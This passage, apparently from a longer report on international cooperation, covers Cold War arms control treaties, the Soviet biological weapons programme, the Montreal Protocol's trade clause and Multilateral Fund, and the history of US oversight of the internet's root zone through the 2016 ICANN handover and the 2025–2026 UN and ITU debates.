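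The American military would have preferred no seabed treaty. If there had to be one, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted it to cover only fixed weapons and to include no right of inspection, because they did not want Soviet inspectors near American installations. Unusually, the United States was considering asking for less inspection than the Soviet Union had offered. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* advised Kissinger in April 1969 that none of the disputed points was "of overriding importance". The General Assembly approved the treaty in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. It opened for signature in February 1971 and entered into force in May 1972.

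The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. President Nixon had already renounced such weapons in November 1969, so the convention required the United States to give up almost nothing more. Britain had proposed a separate biological treaty earlier that year, but until March 1971 the Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. That August the superpowers presented identical drafts. The British draft would have had the UN secretary-general investigate alleged biological attacks. Under the superpowers' text, members take complaints to the Security Council, where both sponsors have a veto. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975 (*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

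The fifth treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention, forbids states from manipulating natural processes as a weapon, for instance by changing the weather or setting off earthquakes. From 1967 to 1972, U.S. aircraft had seeded clouds over Indochina to lengthen the rainy season and turn North Vietnam's supply routes to mud, with doubtful results. Kissinger and Gromyko discussed environmental warfare at the Moscow summit of 1974, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*, and their delegations presented identical drafts in Geneva a year later. The ban covers only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, and Mexico objected that this wording implicitly permitted techniques with lesser effects. The convention opened for signature in May 1977 and entered into force in October 1978.

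Zaleski (2011), a former secretary of the Geneva conference, wrote in *New Types and Systems of WMD* that the seabed and environmental treaties banned "rather exotic weapons" and that governments had practically forgotten both treaties after a few review conferences. Of the five treaties, only the test ban stopped something both powers were doing on a large scale.

### The radiological weapons proposal

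Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. According to Bidgood, Meyer and Potter in *It's time to prohibit radiological weapons*, both superpowers developed and tested such weapons after the Second World War but had given up on them by the late 1950s. A ban therefore seemed to require as little sacrifice from them as the earlier bans had. In July 1979, after about two years of bilateral talks, the two delegations presented the main elements of a treaty in Geneva, but the treaty was never concluded.

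By then the superpowers no longer ran the committee. GAO's *United Nations Special Session On Disarmament* reports that many states were unhappy with the slow pace of disarmament and with the absence of France and China. Nonaligned governments had pressed for a special session of the General Assembly, and in 1978 that session replaced the old committee with a 40-member one that included all five nuclear powers and had a rotating chair. The new committee worked by consensus, so any member could block a text.

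Other members used the negotiation to raise problems that concerned them more. Some wanted the treaty to include commitments to nuclear disarmament. Sweden proposed a ban on attacks against civilian nuclear plants, which could release radioactive material just as a radiological weapon would. The idea gained support after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, but opponents feared that it would prolong the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted some suggestions but rejected those they thought would alter their proposal. The committee separated the discussions of radiological weapons and attacks on nuclear plants in 1982, recombined them in 1984 and separated them again in 1987. By Zaleski's account, the draft was well advanced by 1992, but members still disagreed about what the treaty should cover and how to define a radiological weapon. The working group has not met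 since.

The loss of the co-chairmanship probably explains part of this failure, since the superpowers could no longer decide which amendments to accept. Many delegations also saw little urgency in banning weapons that nobody seemed to have, because governments had kept their radiological programmes secret. Kucharski, Bidgood and Warnke conclude in *Negotiating Draft Radiological Weapons Convention* that the draft was in many ways a means to other goals. Because neither sponsor wanted the weapon, they could easily agree to ban it, but they also had little incentive to make real concessions to win other countries' consent.

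The two former sponsors later took opposite sides. In 2023 the United States proposed a General Assembly resolution that called on states not to use radiological weapons and urged the Geneva conference to negotiate a ban on their use. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 159 votes to 5. Russia voted against it, and its delegate complained that Washington was using the Assembly's authority to impose the plan on the Geneva conference, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Chair, Concluding Session, Says World without Bedrock Treaties Banning Weapons*.

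### The secret Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention got through the committee without such trouble, but the Soviet Union, one of its two main sponsors, then broke it on an enormous scale. The Soviets had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, using germs found in nature. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Soviet leaders decided, sometime between 1969 and 1972, to start a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. Their diplomats were drafting the ban at about the same time.

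The Soviet programme included five military laboratories and a network of nearly 50 research institutes and production plants, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. These worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug enterprise. The violation lasted nearly two decades, and Western governments learned its full extent only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, though Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to calling the work defensive.

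The Soviet documents are still secret, so the motives are partly guesswork. Zilinskas points to biologists who saw military money as a way to bring genetic engineering into a backward Soviet science. American deception may also have encouraged Soviet leaders. In the late 1960s the United States fed the Soviet Union false hints that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped (their findings are summarised in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). The convention the two powers had written together gave neither a way to check on the other.

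In 1995 members began to negotiate a protocol that would add such checks. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, accept visits to them, and admit investigators if another member suspected a violation. On 25 July 2001 the American envoy, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft and that further changes would not make it acceptable. The George W. Bush administration argued that inspections would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats, since the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. The other members did not go ahead without the United States, and the convention still has no inspection system.

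The Soviet case partly supports the American argument. *Nuclear blindness* points out that Western experts could not get into some of the military sites even in the 1990s, when Russia was receiving Western help to convert its former weapons institutes. Inspectors would have struggled to prove what a suspicious laboratory was for. But the Soviet government would have had to keep its lies about dozens of sites consistent through repeated visits, which would have made such a large programme much riskier to run.

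### Rivalry and cheap agreement

The superpowers made these treaties even when relations between them were bad. They signed the test ban less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union softened its position on testing only after the crisis. They agreed on outer space, the seabed and biological weapons while American troops were fighting in Vietnam against forces the Soviet Union was arming. In 1977 Soviet officials shared intelligence with Washington about South African preparations for a nuclear test. Western pressure then stopped the preparations, as War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* recounts.

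A sceptic could argue that the powers agreed only where they gave up little, and the proposals that failed in the same years support this. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and the summary volume of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history concludes that it would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority. It also repeatedly refused to stop making nuclear material for weapons, partly because inspections might reveal how small its stocks were. The United States rejected a nuclear-free zone in Central Europe and a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. In March 1969 Smith told Kissinger that the seabed was the only item before the committee that "appears to be negotiable" (Smith 1969, *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*).

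The superpowers also limited weapons that they valued. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences and long-range missiles, both of which they were building. They negotiated those agreements with each other alone, outside the Geneva committee, and each could check the other's compliance by satellite. The test ban also restricted an active programme, and each side could detect most violations from outside. The superpowers seem to have been more willing to give up something useful than to admit foreign inspectors. The biological convention required no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could sign it without complying, a result the Americans had not intended.

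A treaty may also require little sacrifice because it comes early. Nixon said that a seabed treaty would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", and it is easier to give up a weapon before an army has bought it and a factory depends on it. But governments must then decide with little idea of what they are giving up. When officials discussed the seabed, President Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, asked whether it was riskier to close off a new class of weapons or to develop it, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*. Neither superpower is known to have put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, but missile submarines were already harder to find than a fixed launcher would have been, so both countries might well have kept their weapons off the seabed without a treaty.

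## The ozone treaty: one leading state brings in the rest

Unlike nuclear weapons on the seabed, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in wide use when governments began to discuss limits on them. They were in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans around the world, and earned their makers billions of dollars. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required the first international cuts. The United States pressed for it against the resistance of its European allies, rather than sponsoring it jointly with another power.

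In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise slowly to the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs, and an American company, DuPont, was the largest producer. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how a DuPont executive told senators that the theory was speculative, while American consumers cut demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most spray cans, at little cost to anyone.

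Most European governments settled for voluntary codes, and Europe overtook the United States as a source of CFCs. When the United States began asking for a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols in 1983, the European Community proposed a cap on production capacity instead. It had already adopted such a cap for its own members, whose factories had so much spare capacity that output could have grown for years under it. Each side was asking the rest of the world to adopt the rule it already followed. The talks produced only the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which provides for joint research and monitoring but requires no cuts.

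Richard Benedick, who became the chief American negotiator, blamed a few companies for the Community's position. Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee that executives of Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries, France's Atochem and similar companies often served on official delegations, and that the Americans once came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. But American policy had wavered. In 1982, under President Reagan, members of the American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 had they known what they had since learned.

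### From a freeze to a 50% cut

Several things moved the United States beyond its aerosol proposal. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. This "ozone hole" alarmed the public, though some historians think it had little direct effect on the negotiations. In 1986 NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded in an assessment that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. DuPont also changed its position that year and supported an international freeze on emissions. It was making progress on substitutes, and it wanted as many countries as possible to join so that production would not move to those that stayed out. Some in the Community suspected that American companies had already secretly developed substitutes.

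Secretary of State George Shultz appointed Benedick in the summer of 1986, more than a year before the final session. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) argues that this gave Benedick time to build support at home for the American position. He needed that support because the Reagan administration was divided. The EPA wanted steep cuts, the White House budget office was sceptical, and some officials would accept a freeze but no reductions. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least 50% and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. By Benedick's account, which Sunstein quotes, a major break came when the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost.

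The United States proposed an eventual reduction of 95%, and Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway also wanted strict controls. The Community, led by France, Italy and Britain, preferred to wait for more evidence. Mostafa Tolba did the most to bring the two camps together. He was an Egyptian microbiologist who directed the UN Environment Programme, which hosted the talks. In the spring of 1987 he began to meet privately with the heads of the main delegations and put forward a draft, so that governments could bargain over a text that neither the United States nor the Community had written. Tolba could not threaten to close a market and had little money to offer. He exercised what Young calls entrepreneurial leadership, much as Tommy Koh did in the talks on the law of the sea.

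Delegates from more than sixty countries, over half of them developing, met in Montreal on 8 September 1987. Benedick's deputy recalled in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that the United States effectively had two delegations there. Benedick spent most of his time in a back room arguing over the size and date of the cut, while the deputy negotiated the article that would contain them, with both left blank.

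The final treaty required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, about halfway between the American proposal and the freeze the Community had offered. It also required a freeze from 1992 on halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries could increase their use up to a set level for ten years, then had another ten years to halve it. The treaty also provided for expert panels and regular reviews, so that members could tighten the limits as evidence came in. Members can change the schedule for a listed chemical without new ratifications, but adding a chemical requires an amendment, which governments have to ratify.

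Only 24 countries and the European Commission signed at first. The treaty entered into force in January 1989. Its members agreed in London the following year to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000. By then the Community was calling for a clear timetable, and Imperial Chemical Industries had seen it could make money from substitutes.

Benedick's account puts the United States at the centre of the story, and he had an obvious stake in it. Edward Parson, the historian of the negotiations whom Sunstein relies on most, credits the 50% cut mainly to a few activist American officials who took an extreme position and held it for months against growing opposition at home and abroad. That fits the record better than a picture of one government with a settled purpose. If the budget office had won the argument in 1987, the United States would have been just as powerful but would probably have used its power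 to push for a freeze. Focusing on the United States also leaves out the Nordic countries, some of which banned CFCs in aerosols at about the same time, and understates Tolba's role.

### Why it paid to lead

Sunstein argues that the United States led because its officials expected the country to gain enormously. His main evidence comes from Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005), which reports the EPA's estimates from the time. The money figures in the table are benefits and costs to the United States alone, in billions of 1985 dollars.

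| | No controls | United States cuts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The second column shows that the cuts were worth making even if no other country followed, which made the group "privileged" in Olson's terms. The benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the costs, so the conclusion would hold even if the EPA had overstated the benefits by a factor of fifty.

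But the United States could not protect the ozone layer alone. Its cuts would have reduced the expected loss in 2050 by about a third but made almost no difference by 2100, because other countries' emissions were growing. Other countries' participation was worth another $2.2 trillion to the United States at no extra cost, so it had a strong reason to seek a treaty as well as act first.

These figures depend heavily on benefits in the distant future. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and it gave the later deaths substantial weight by using a low discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits. A 1997 Canadian study extended only to 2060 and estimated about 333,500 deaths avoided worldwide, but it still put the protocol's net benefits at roughly $900 billion.

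It is less certain that such totals move governments. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that national policy does not always follow aggregate costs and benefits. The legal scholar Daniel Magraw also doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable, according to a summary of his reply by the editors of Sunstein's article. The European case supports the first objection. Many Europeans are fair-skinned and burn as easily as Americans, so a similar calculation would probably have favoured deep cuts there too, yet the Community resisted them until the end. The two sides differed most clearly in their industries. American companies had already lost most of their aerosol market and were working on substitutes, while European companies still had large CFC exports to protect.

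Sunstein allows for this in part, since he treats the weakness of industry's opposition as one sign that the costs would be low. In the United States, the national totals and the main producers' interests came to favor the same policy in 1986, so the American case alone cannot show which mattered more. If CFCs were going to be restricted at home, DuPont would rather see its foreign competitors restricted too, which was reason enough to support a treaty even if it did not want one for its own sake.

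### The trade clause

American leadership explains how the rules came about but not why nearly every country accepted them. A state outside the treaty would benefit from the same ozone layer as the members and could keep selling cheap CFCs. Barrett credits the trade clause, which bans trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them.

Suppose there are ten equal states. Complying costs each state 4, net of what it gains from its own cuts. Trade in refrigerators and similar goods is worth 1 to a state for each trading partner. A state that joins the treaty pays the 4 and loses its trade with every state still outside, while a state that stays out pays nothing to comply but loses its trade with every member. Other states' cuts protect a state whether or not it joins, so they do not affect its choice.

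| Other states already in | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 9 |

Staying out is cheaper for a country while six or fewer of the others belong. Once seven belong, joining is cheaper, and each new member increases the advantage. The two stable outcomes are therefore that nobody joins or that everybody does. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* gives the same reasoning without numbers: as more countries joined, the market open to the rest shrank, until they reached a tipping point and were all but forced to join.

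The difficulty is getting the first seven to join. The protocol addressed this partly by requiring ratification by at least eleven states or regional bodies, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, before it entered into force, so no government risked being bound with only a handful of others. Real states are also far from equal. The United States and the European Community were such large markets that once they agreed with each other, smaller countries had much to lose by staying out. The United States was exercising structural leadership, but it could not have done so nearly as well without the Europeans.

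Threats to restrict trade often fail because carrying them out hurts the states that made them. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett argues that the ozone treaty's threat was credible because members feared "leakage", the movement of CFC production to countries outside the treaty. Members would lose business to leakage and the ozone layer would be no better off, so they had their own reasons to block the trade. The treaty limits both production and consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. The limit on consumption leaves outsiders with a smaller market to sell to.

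Governments had also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as electronic parts cleaned with the chemicals. Experts found that customs officers could not enforce such a ban, and the members never adopted it. A trade clause works best when inspectors can tell from the product itself whether it is banned.

By 2009 members had never had to use the restrictions against an outsider. Barrett's theory predicts this, but the lack of any use also makes the theory hard to test, because countries had other reasons to join. Substitutes were cheaper than expected, and many countries had cut their emissions before the treaty took effect and by more than it required. Sunstein infers that the ozone problem was never a true prisoners' dilemma for the main states, though he thinks some countries would have cut less, or not at all, without an agreement.

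In November 2025, the treaty's members suspended a member's trading rights for the first time, barring North Korea from trading HCFCs with other members. HCFCs are substitutes for CFCs that do less damage to ozone but must still be phased out. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) lists the suspension among the decisions on compliance.

### The Multilateral Fund

The threat of losing trade was on its own a weak reason for developing countries to join the treaty. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for more than 90% of the world's CFCs. Governments in much of Africa and Asia also had less to gain from the treaty, because the skin cancers that ultraviolet light causes mainly affect people with light skin.

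In London in 1990, the members created the Multilateral Fund, which makes side payments to developing countries. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a new coolant, but not the cost of the factory itself. Richer members contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. China joined the protocol in 1991.

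In the example above, a state whose compliance costs the Fund covers in full would no longer pay the compliance cost of 4. With five other members, it would lose 4 in trade by joining and 5 by staying out, so the tipping point falls from seven to five. Barrett stresses that payments and trade restrictions support each other. Because the payments leave a poor country no worse off inside the treaty than if the treaty did not exist, it is easier to defend punishing countries that stay out.

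By 2009 richer countries had contributed over $2.5 billion to the Fund. The United States has provided roughly a quarter of the Fund's money since 1991, which would come to a little over $600 million by that date. By the EPA's figures, other countries' participation was worth thousands of times as much to the United States, so the Fund was a cheap way to secure it. The Fund was also much easier to justify than the aid for smallpox eradication that Washington had been reluctant to pay, because it created customers for American equipment.

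### The Kigali Amendment and American policy since 2020

Many users of CFCs switched, directly or by way of HCFCs, to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the protocol's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and amended it to reduce HFCs. The amendment made the ozone treaty a climate treaty as well. It uses the same fund and a similar trade clause, which takes effect once enough countries have joined. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, the Institute of Directors' republication of an article by Barrett and others, argues that this structure made ratification worthwhile for every country and helps explain why both parties in the US Senate supported the amendment.

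The Kigali Amendment entered into force in January 2019 without the United States. Congress passed a law to phase down HFCs in 2020, during President Trump's first term, and the United States ratified the amendment in 2022, as the 138th country to do so. The journalist Sara Schonhardt reports in *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (2025) that the US Chamber of Commerce was a leading supporter of both steps because it expected them to open foreign markets to American products. By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

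The older rules have largely worked. Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that, if countries kept to the rules, the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. In November 2025 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin again described the layer as healing.

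American support has become less certain since Trump returned to office. In 2025 the administration asked Congress to cancel $437 million it had already approved for international organisations, including money for the protocol. Schonhardt thought the United States was unlikely to withdraw, because doing so could hurt American businesses. The administration's budget request for 2026 also kept the EPA's work on the domestic rules that carry out the treaty.

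The United States still took part in the 2026 talks on the Fund, and argued for a smaller Fund. At a meeting in Bangkok that July, its delegates said that the treaty's expert panel had estimated the cost of "maximalist" scenarios and that the previous round of funding had far exceeded what developing countries needed. Australia also thought the last round was too generous, and Canada, Japan and the European Union asked for more realistic estimates. China, Indonesia and others wanted the Fund to match the needs the experts had identified.

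allAfrica reported that the experts' revised estimate for 2027 to 2029 was between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. In November the members settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier rounds, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous round was almost $1 billion. If the United States contributed its usual quarter of the $360 million in new money, it would pay about $30 million a year.

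Other rich countries could easily cover that sum if they wanted to. American scientific work would be harder to replace, because NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration help monitor the atmosphere for signs that countries are breaking the rules. Such measurements exposed illegal emissions of one CFC in the 2010s, and they now show more HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, than governments report. At the November 2026 meeting, members asked their scientists to study the discrepancy further but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them.

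## Internet naming: a regime held by one state, then handed over

No treaty sets the rules for internet names. The United States had the final say over them for almost two decades through ordinary government contracts, and it let the last contract expire in 2016. It did not need the trade ban and fund that the ozone treaty used to bring other countries in, because their networks already used the same system of names.

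### Why control of the root matters

Computers on the internet find each other by numeric addresses. The domain name system translates names such as un.org into those numbers, working from right to left. A computer looking up un.org first contacts a root server, which directs it to the machines that hold the directory for .org. Those machines direct it to the ones that hold the address of un.org. The root, at the top of this hierarchy, is a fairly small file that lists every ending, or top-level domain, such as .com, .org or .cn, with the addresses of the machines that hold each directory. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, publish identical copies of the file from servers around the world.

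Whoever approves changes to this file decides which endings exist and who runs them. If the approver deleted .cn, Chinese websites would stay connected, but people elsewhere could no longer find them by name once stored copies of the old file expired. If the approver gave .cn to a new operator, that operator would control every name under it. The approver's power covers only whole endings. Internet traffic does not pass through the root, so the approver cannot read email or remove individual pages.

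The power also depends on voluntary use. A country with a tenth of the world's users could set up its own root, but wherever its list differed from the common one, its businesses would have names that the other nine tenths could not reach. Economists call this a coordination problem, because everyone gains from using the same root and nobody gains much by being the only one to leave. Leaving mostly hurts the state that does it, unlike secretly building a banned weapon, which gives a state an advantage over those that comply. The common root therefore needs little enforcement, but is also hard to replace for governments that dislike its controller.

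### From Jon Postel to ICANN

Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept these lists for most of the internet's early history. Under research contracts with the US Defense Department, he recorded who held which numbers and decided who would run each country's domain. From 1993 the company Network Solutions registered names under an agreement with the National Science Foundation, and in 1995 it began to charge for registration. It had a monopoly on .com names at a time when they were becoming valuable.

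In 1997 Postel and other engineers tried to settle the matter themselves with a plan for new domain endings and an oversight body in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, agreed to act as the plan's depositary. The American government would not support the plan, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright complained that the ITU's staff had acted without their members' approval. In January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of the root servers and asked them to copy the file from his machine instead of the one at Network Solutions. Twelve servers took copies of the file, and eight of them switched to his machine. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, telephoned Postel and told him to undo the change. Postel did so and described the change as a test. Engineers evidently could move the root with an email but would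 not keep it against the American government's wishes.

The Commerce Department published a first policy paper, the Green Paper, within days. European governments found it too American. The final version, the White Paper of June 1998, called for a private non-profit corporation with an internationally representative board, and said the US government expected to withdraw by September 2000. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was set up in California in September 1998 to fill this role. Companies, engineers, ordinary users and governments take part in its decisions, an arrangement known as the multistakeholder model. Governments have an advisory committee but do not run the organisation.

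The Commerce Department did not give up its role on schedule. *NTIA begins transition of Root DNS Management* (Wanner, 2014) describes how three bodies shared management of the root. ICANN checked each request for a change, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) approved it, and Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions, edited and distributed the root zone file.

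U.S. officials described their role as clerical, and NTIA is not known to have refused a change that ICANN recommended. But in June 2005 the government announced that it would keep that role indefinitely. Six weeks later, after thousands of Americans had written to object to a planned .xxx domain for pornography, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay it. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007 and approved it only in 2011. Other governments saw the episode as a sign that American domestic politics could affect what went into the root.

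### The campaign for an intergovernmental body

Many governments thought a resource the whole world used should belong to the United Nations system. They raised this at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Delegates in Geneva could not agree on who should govern the internet and handed the question to a working group. According to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, the group proposed a discussion forum open to everyone but left the role of governments unresolved.

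China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the states that wanted an intergovernmental body. In September 2005 the European Union also called for a new model in which governments would set principles for the naming system. The United States had not expected this from its allies. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote to the British government, which then held the EU presidency, to ask the EU to reconsider.

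The compromise in Tunis left the United States in control of the root. It created the Internet Governance Forum, which discusses policy but does not negotiate, and promised "enhanced cooperation" among governments, a phrase each side could interpret as it liked. Two later UN working groups on enhanced cooperation produced only controversial reports, according to CircleID.

The next attempt came in Dubai in December 2012, when the ITU's members met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on telephone and data traffic between countries. Russia and several Arab states proposed giving governments equal rights to manage internet names and addresses. They withdrew the proposal during the conference, but the final treaty included new articles on network security and spam, and an attached resolution stated that all governments should have an equal role in internet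 governance. The United States had accepted almost the same wording in Tunis, but objected to it in Dubai because it would now guide the work of an agency in which only governments vote.

Eighty-nine states signed, among them China, Russia, Brazil and most African and Arab countries. Fifty-five did not, including the United States, Japan, India and every member of the European Union. The new version took effect in January 2015, and two versions of the regulations have been in force since. The split showed that most of the states present were willing to give the ITU some role in internet policy, but it did not affect the root, which the treaty did not cover.

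In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began disclosing how much of the world's internet traffic the agency was collecting. Control of the root had not helped the agency do this, but the disclosures made it much harder for Washington to present itself as a neutral guardian. That October the heads of ICANN and the other main technical bodies met in Montevideo, Uruguay, and called for a faster end to ICANN's special tie to one government. The Internet Commerce Association's *U.S. Plans to Relinquish IANA Contract in 2015* (2014) links these events to the American decision that followed. Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, pointed out that a single government's role had caused concern for more than a decade, even though that government had not been very "hands-on".

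### The handover

On 14 March 2014, NTIA (2014) announced that it intended to hand its role to "the global multistakeholder community" and asked ICANN to organise a proposal. It would not accept a plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation. The proposal also had to keep the naming system secure and stable, keep the internet open, meet the needs of those who relied on the service, and have broad support.

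Both sides of the old argument welcomed the announcement. UN officials called it a major step towards the multilateral governance the UN had long advocated, according to Scoop's *UN Officials Applaud United States Intent to Transition Oversight* (2014), although the condition excluded any UN body. Hamadoun Touré, the head of the ITU, also welcomed it. Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance whom CircleID (2014) quotes, was more worried that ICANN itself, like any organisation, would try to gain autonomy, and thought it would need "countervailing forces" to keep it in check.

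Much of the next two years went into designing those forces. A coordinating group of thirty people combined plans from the three communities responsible for names, numeric addresses and technical standards. ICANN sent the result to NTIA in March 2016. Under the plan, a new ICANN affiliate would process changes to the root under contract, its customers would monitor the work, and the naming community could eventually move the work elsewhere if ICANN did it badly. Five groups within ICANN, including the governments' committee, gained the power to block budgets and remove directors. The board would also need 60% of its votes, instead of a simple majority, to reject the governments' consensus advice.

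Members of Congress had objected from the start. One lawmaker insisted that the contract should "under no circumstances" pass to a government (ICANN, 2014). Congress barred NTIA from spending money on the handover, and the department extended the contract by a year, to 30 September 2016. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the change would let Russia, China and Iran censor what Americans could read online. Large American technology companies supported the handover, and supporters replied that ICANN could not censor websites and that keeping American control would strengthen the case for a UN takeover. Cruz failed to add another ban to that September's spending bill. Four states then sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas refused to intervene, and the contract expired at midnight on 30 September.

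### What changed, and what the United States kept

Internet users noticed no difference after the handover. It removed only NTIA's approval, so changes now go directly from ICANN's affiliate to Verisign. The US government would also find it hard to take the role back. In 2018, under President Trump, NTIA asked the public whether it should "unwind" the handover, but took no action.

American law still applies to ICANN, which remains a California corporation with its main office, under its bylaws, in Los Angeles County. Because of American sanctions, it may need a Treasury licence before dealing with someone in a sanctioned country. Verisign, a Virginia company, still runs .com under an agreement with the Commerce Department, and American courts can order it to hand over individual .com names.

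Three cases suggest how far this leverage goes. Victims of attacks that Iran had sponsored asked American courts to give them Iran's .ir domain as compensation. An appeals court refused in August 2016, partly because the transfer would harm everyone who used .ir names. In 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to reject the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm, and ICANN rejected it two weeks later. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains from the root. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral, and the American government did not force it to act. American authorities can influence ICANN's business decisions, but so far nobody has used American law to remove a country's domains from the root, though Congress could still pass a law that tried to do so.

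### The contest in 2025 and 2026

The argument over the role of governments resumed at the UN's twenty-year review of the summit, which ended in December 2025. Russia and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China, wanted governments to have a larger role. Some governments proposed a separate track within the Internet Governance Forum where states would negotiate recommendations. Opponents saw this as a way to turn the forum into an intergovernmental body. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that the EU and others defended the multistakeholder principles.

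The United States caused more uncertainty than its old rivals. On 12 December, with 55 of the draft's 127 paragraphs still in dispute, it announced that it could not support the text. Leading American technology organisations then wrote to the State Department, asking it to keep supporting the forum and the multistakeholder approach. On 17 December the United States was the last to explain its position before adoption, and it did not call for a vote. Its delegate objected to any standard that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet", according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the text by consensus, making the forum permanent and inviting governments to hold a dialogue there, with everyone else taking part, instead of a negotiating track.

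The contest then moved to the ITU's plenipotentiary conference, which sets the agency's priorities every four years and met in Doha in November 2026. Beforehand, ICANN's *Geopolitical, Legislative, and Regulatory Developments Update* (2026) warned that governments might call another treaty conference like the one in Dubai, perhaps for 2028. It also warned that they might let an ITU working group that only states can join discuss how the internet operates and recommend policies.

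Russia and its neighbours led the push for a new treaty conference. RCC (2026), the regional telecommunications body for post-Soviet states, describes proposals from Belarus, Tajikistan and Russian companies to convene a conference and revise the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs). China has been less specific. The ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) lists a paper by China and South Africa on reviewing the regulations periodically, and a later Chinese paper on new trends that might affect them. The EU opposed both a new conference and any substantive revision (Council of the EU, *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026*, 2026). The United States has also resisted reopening the regulations since the Dubai conference.

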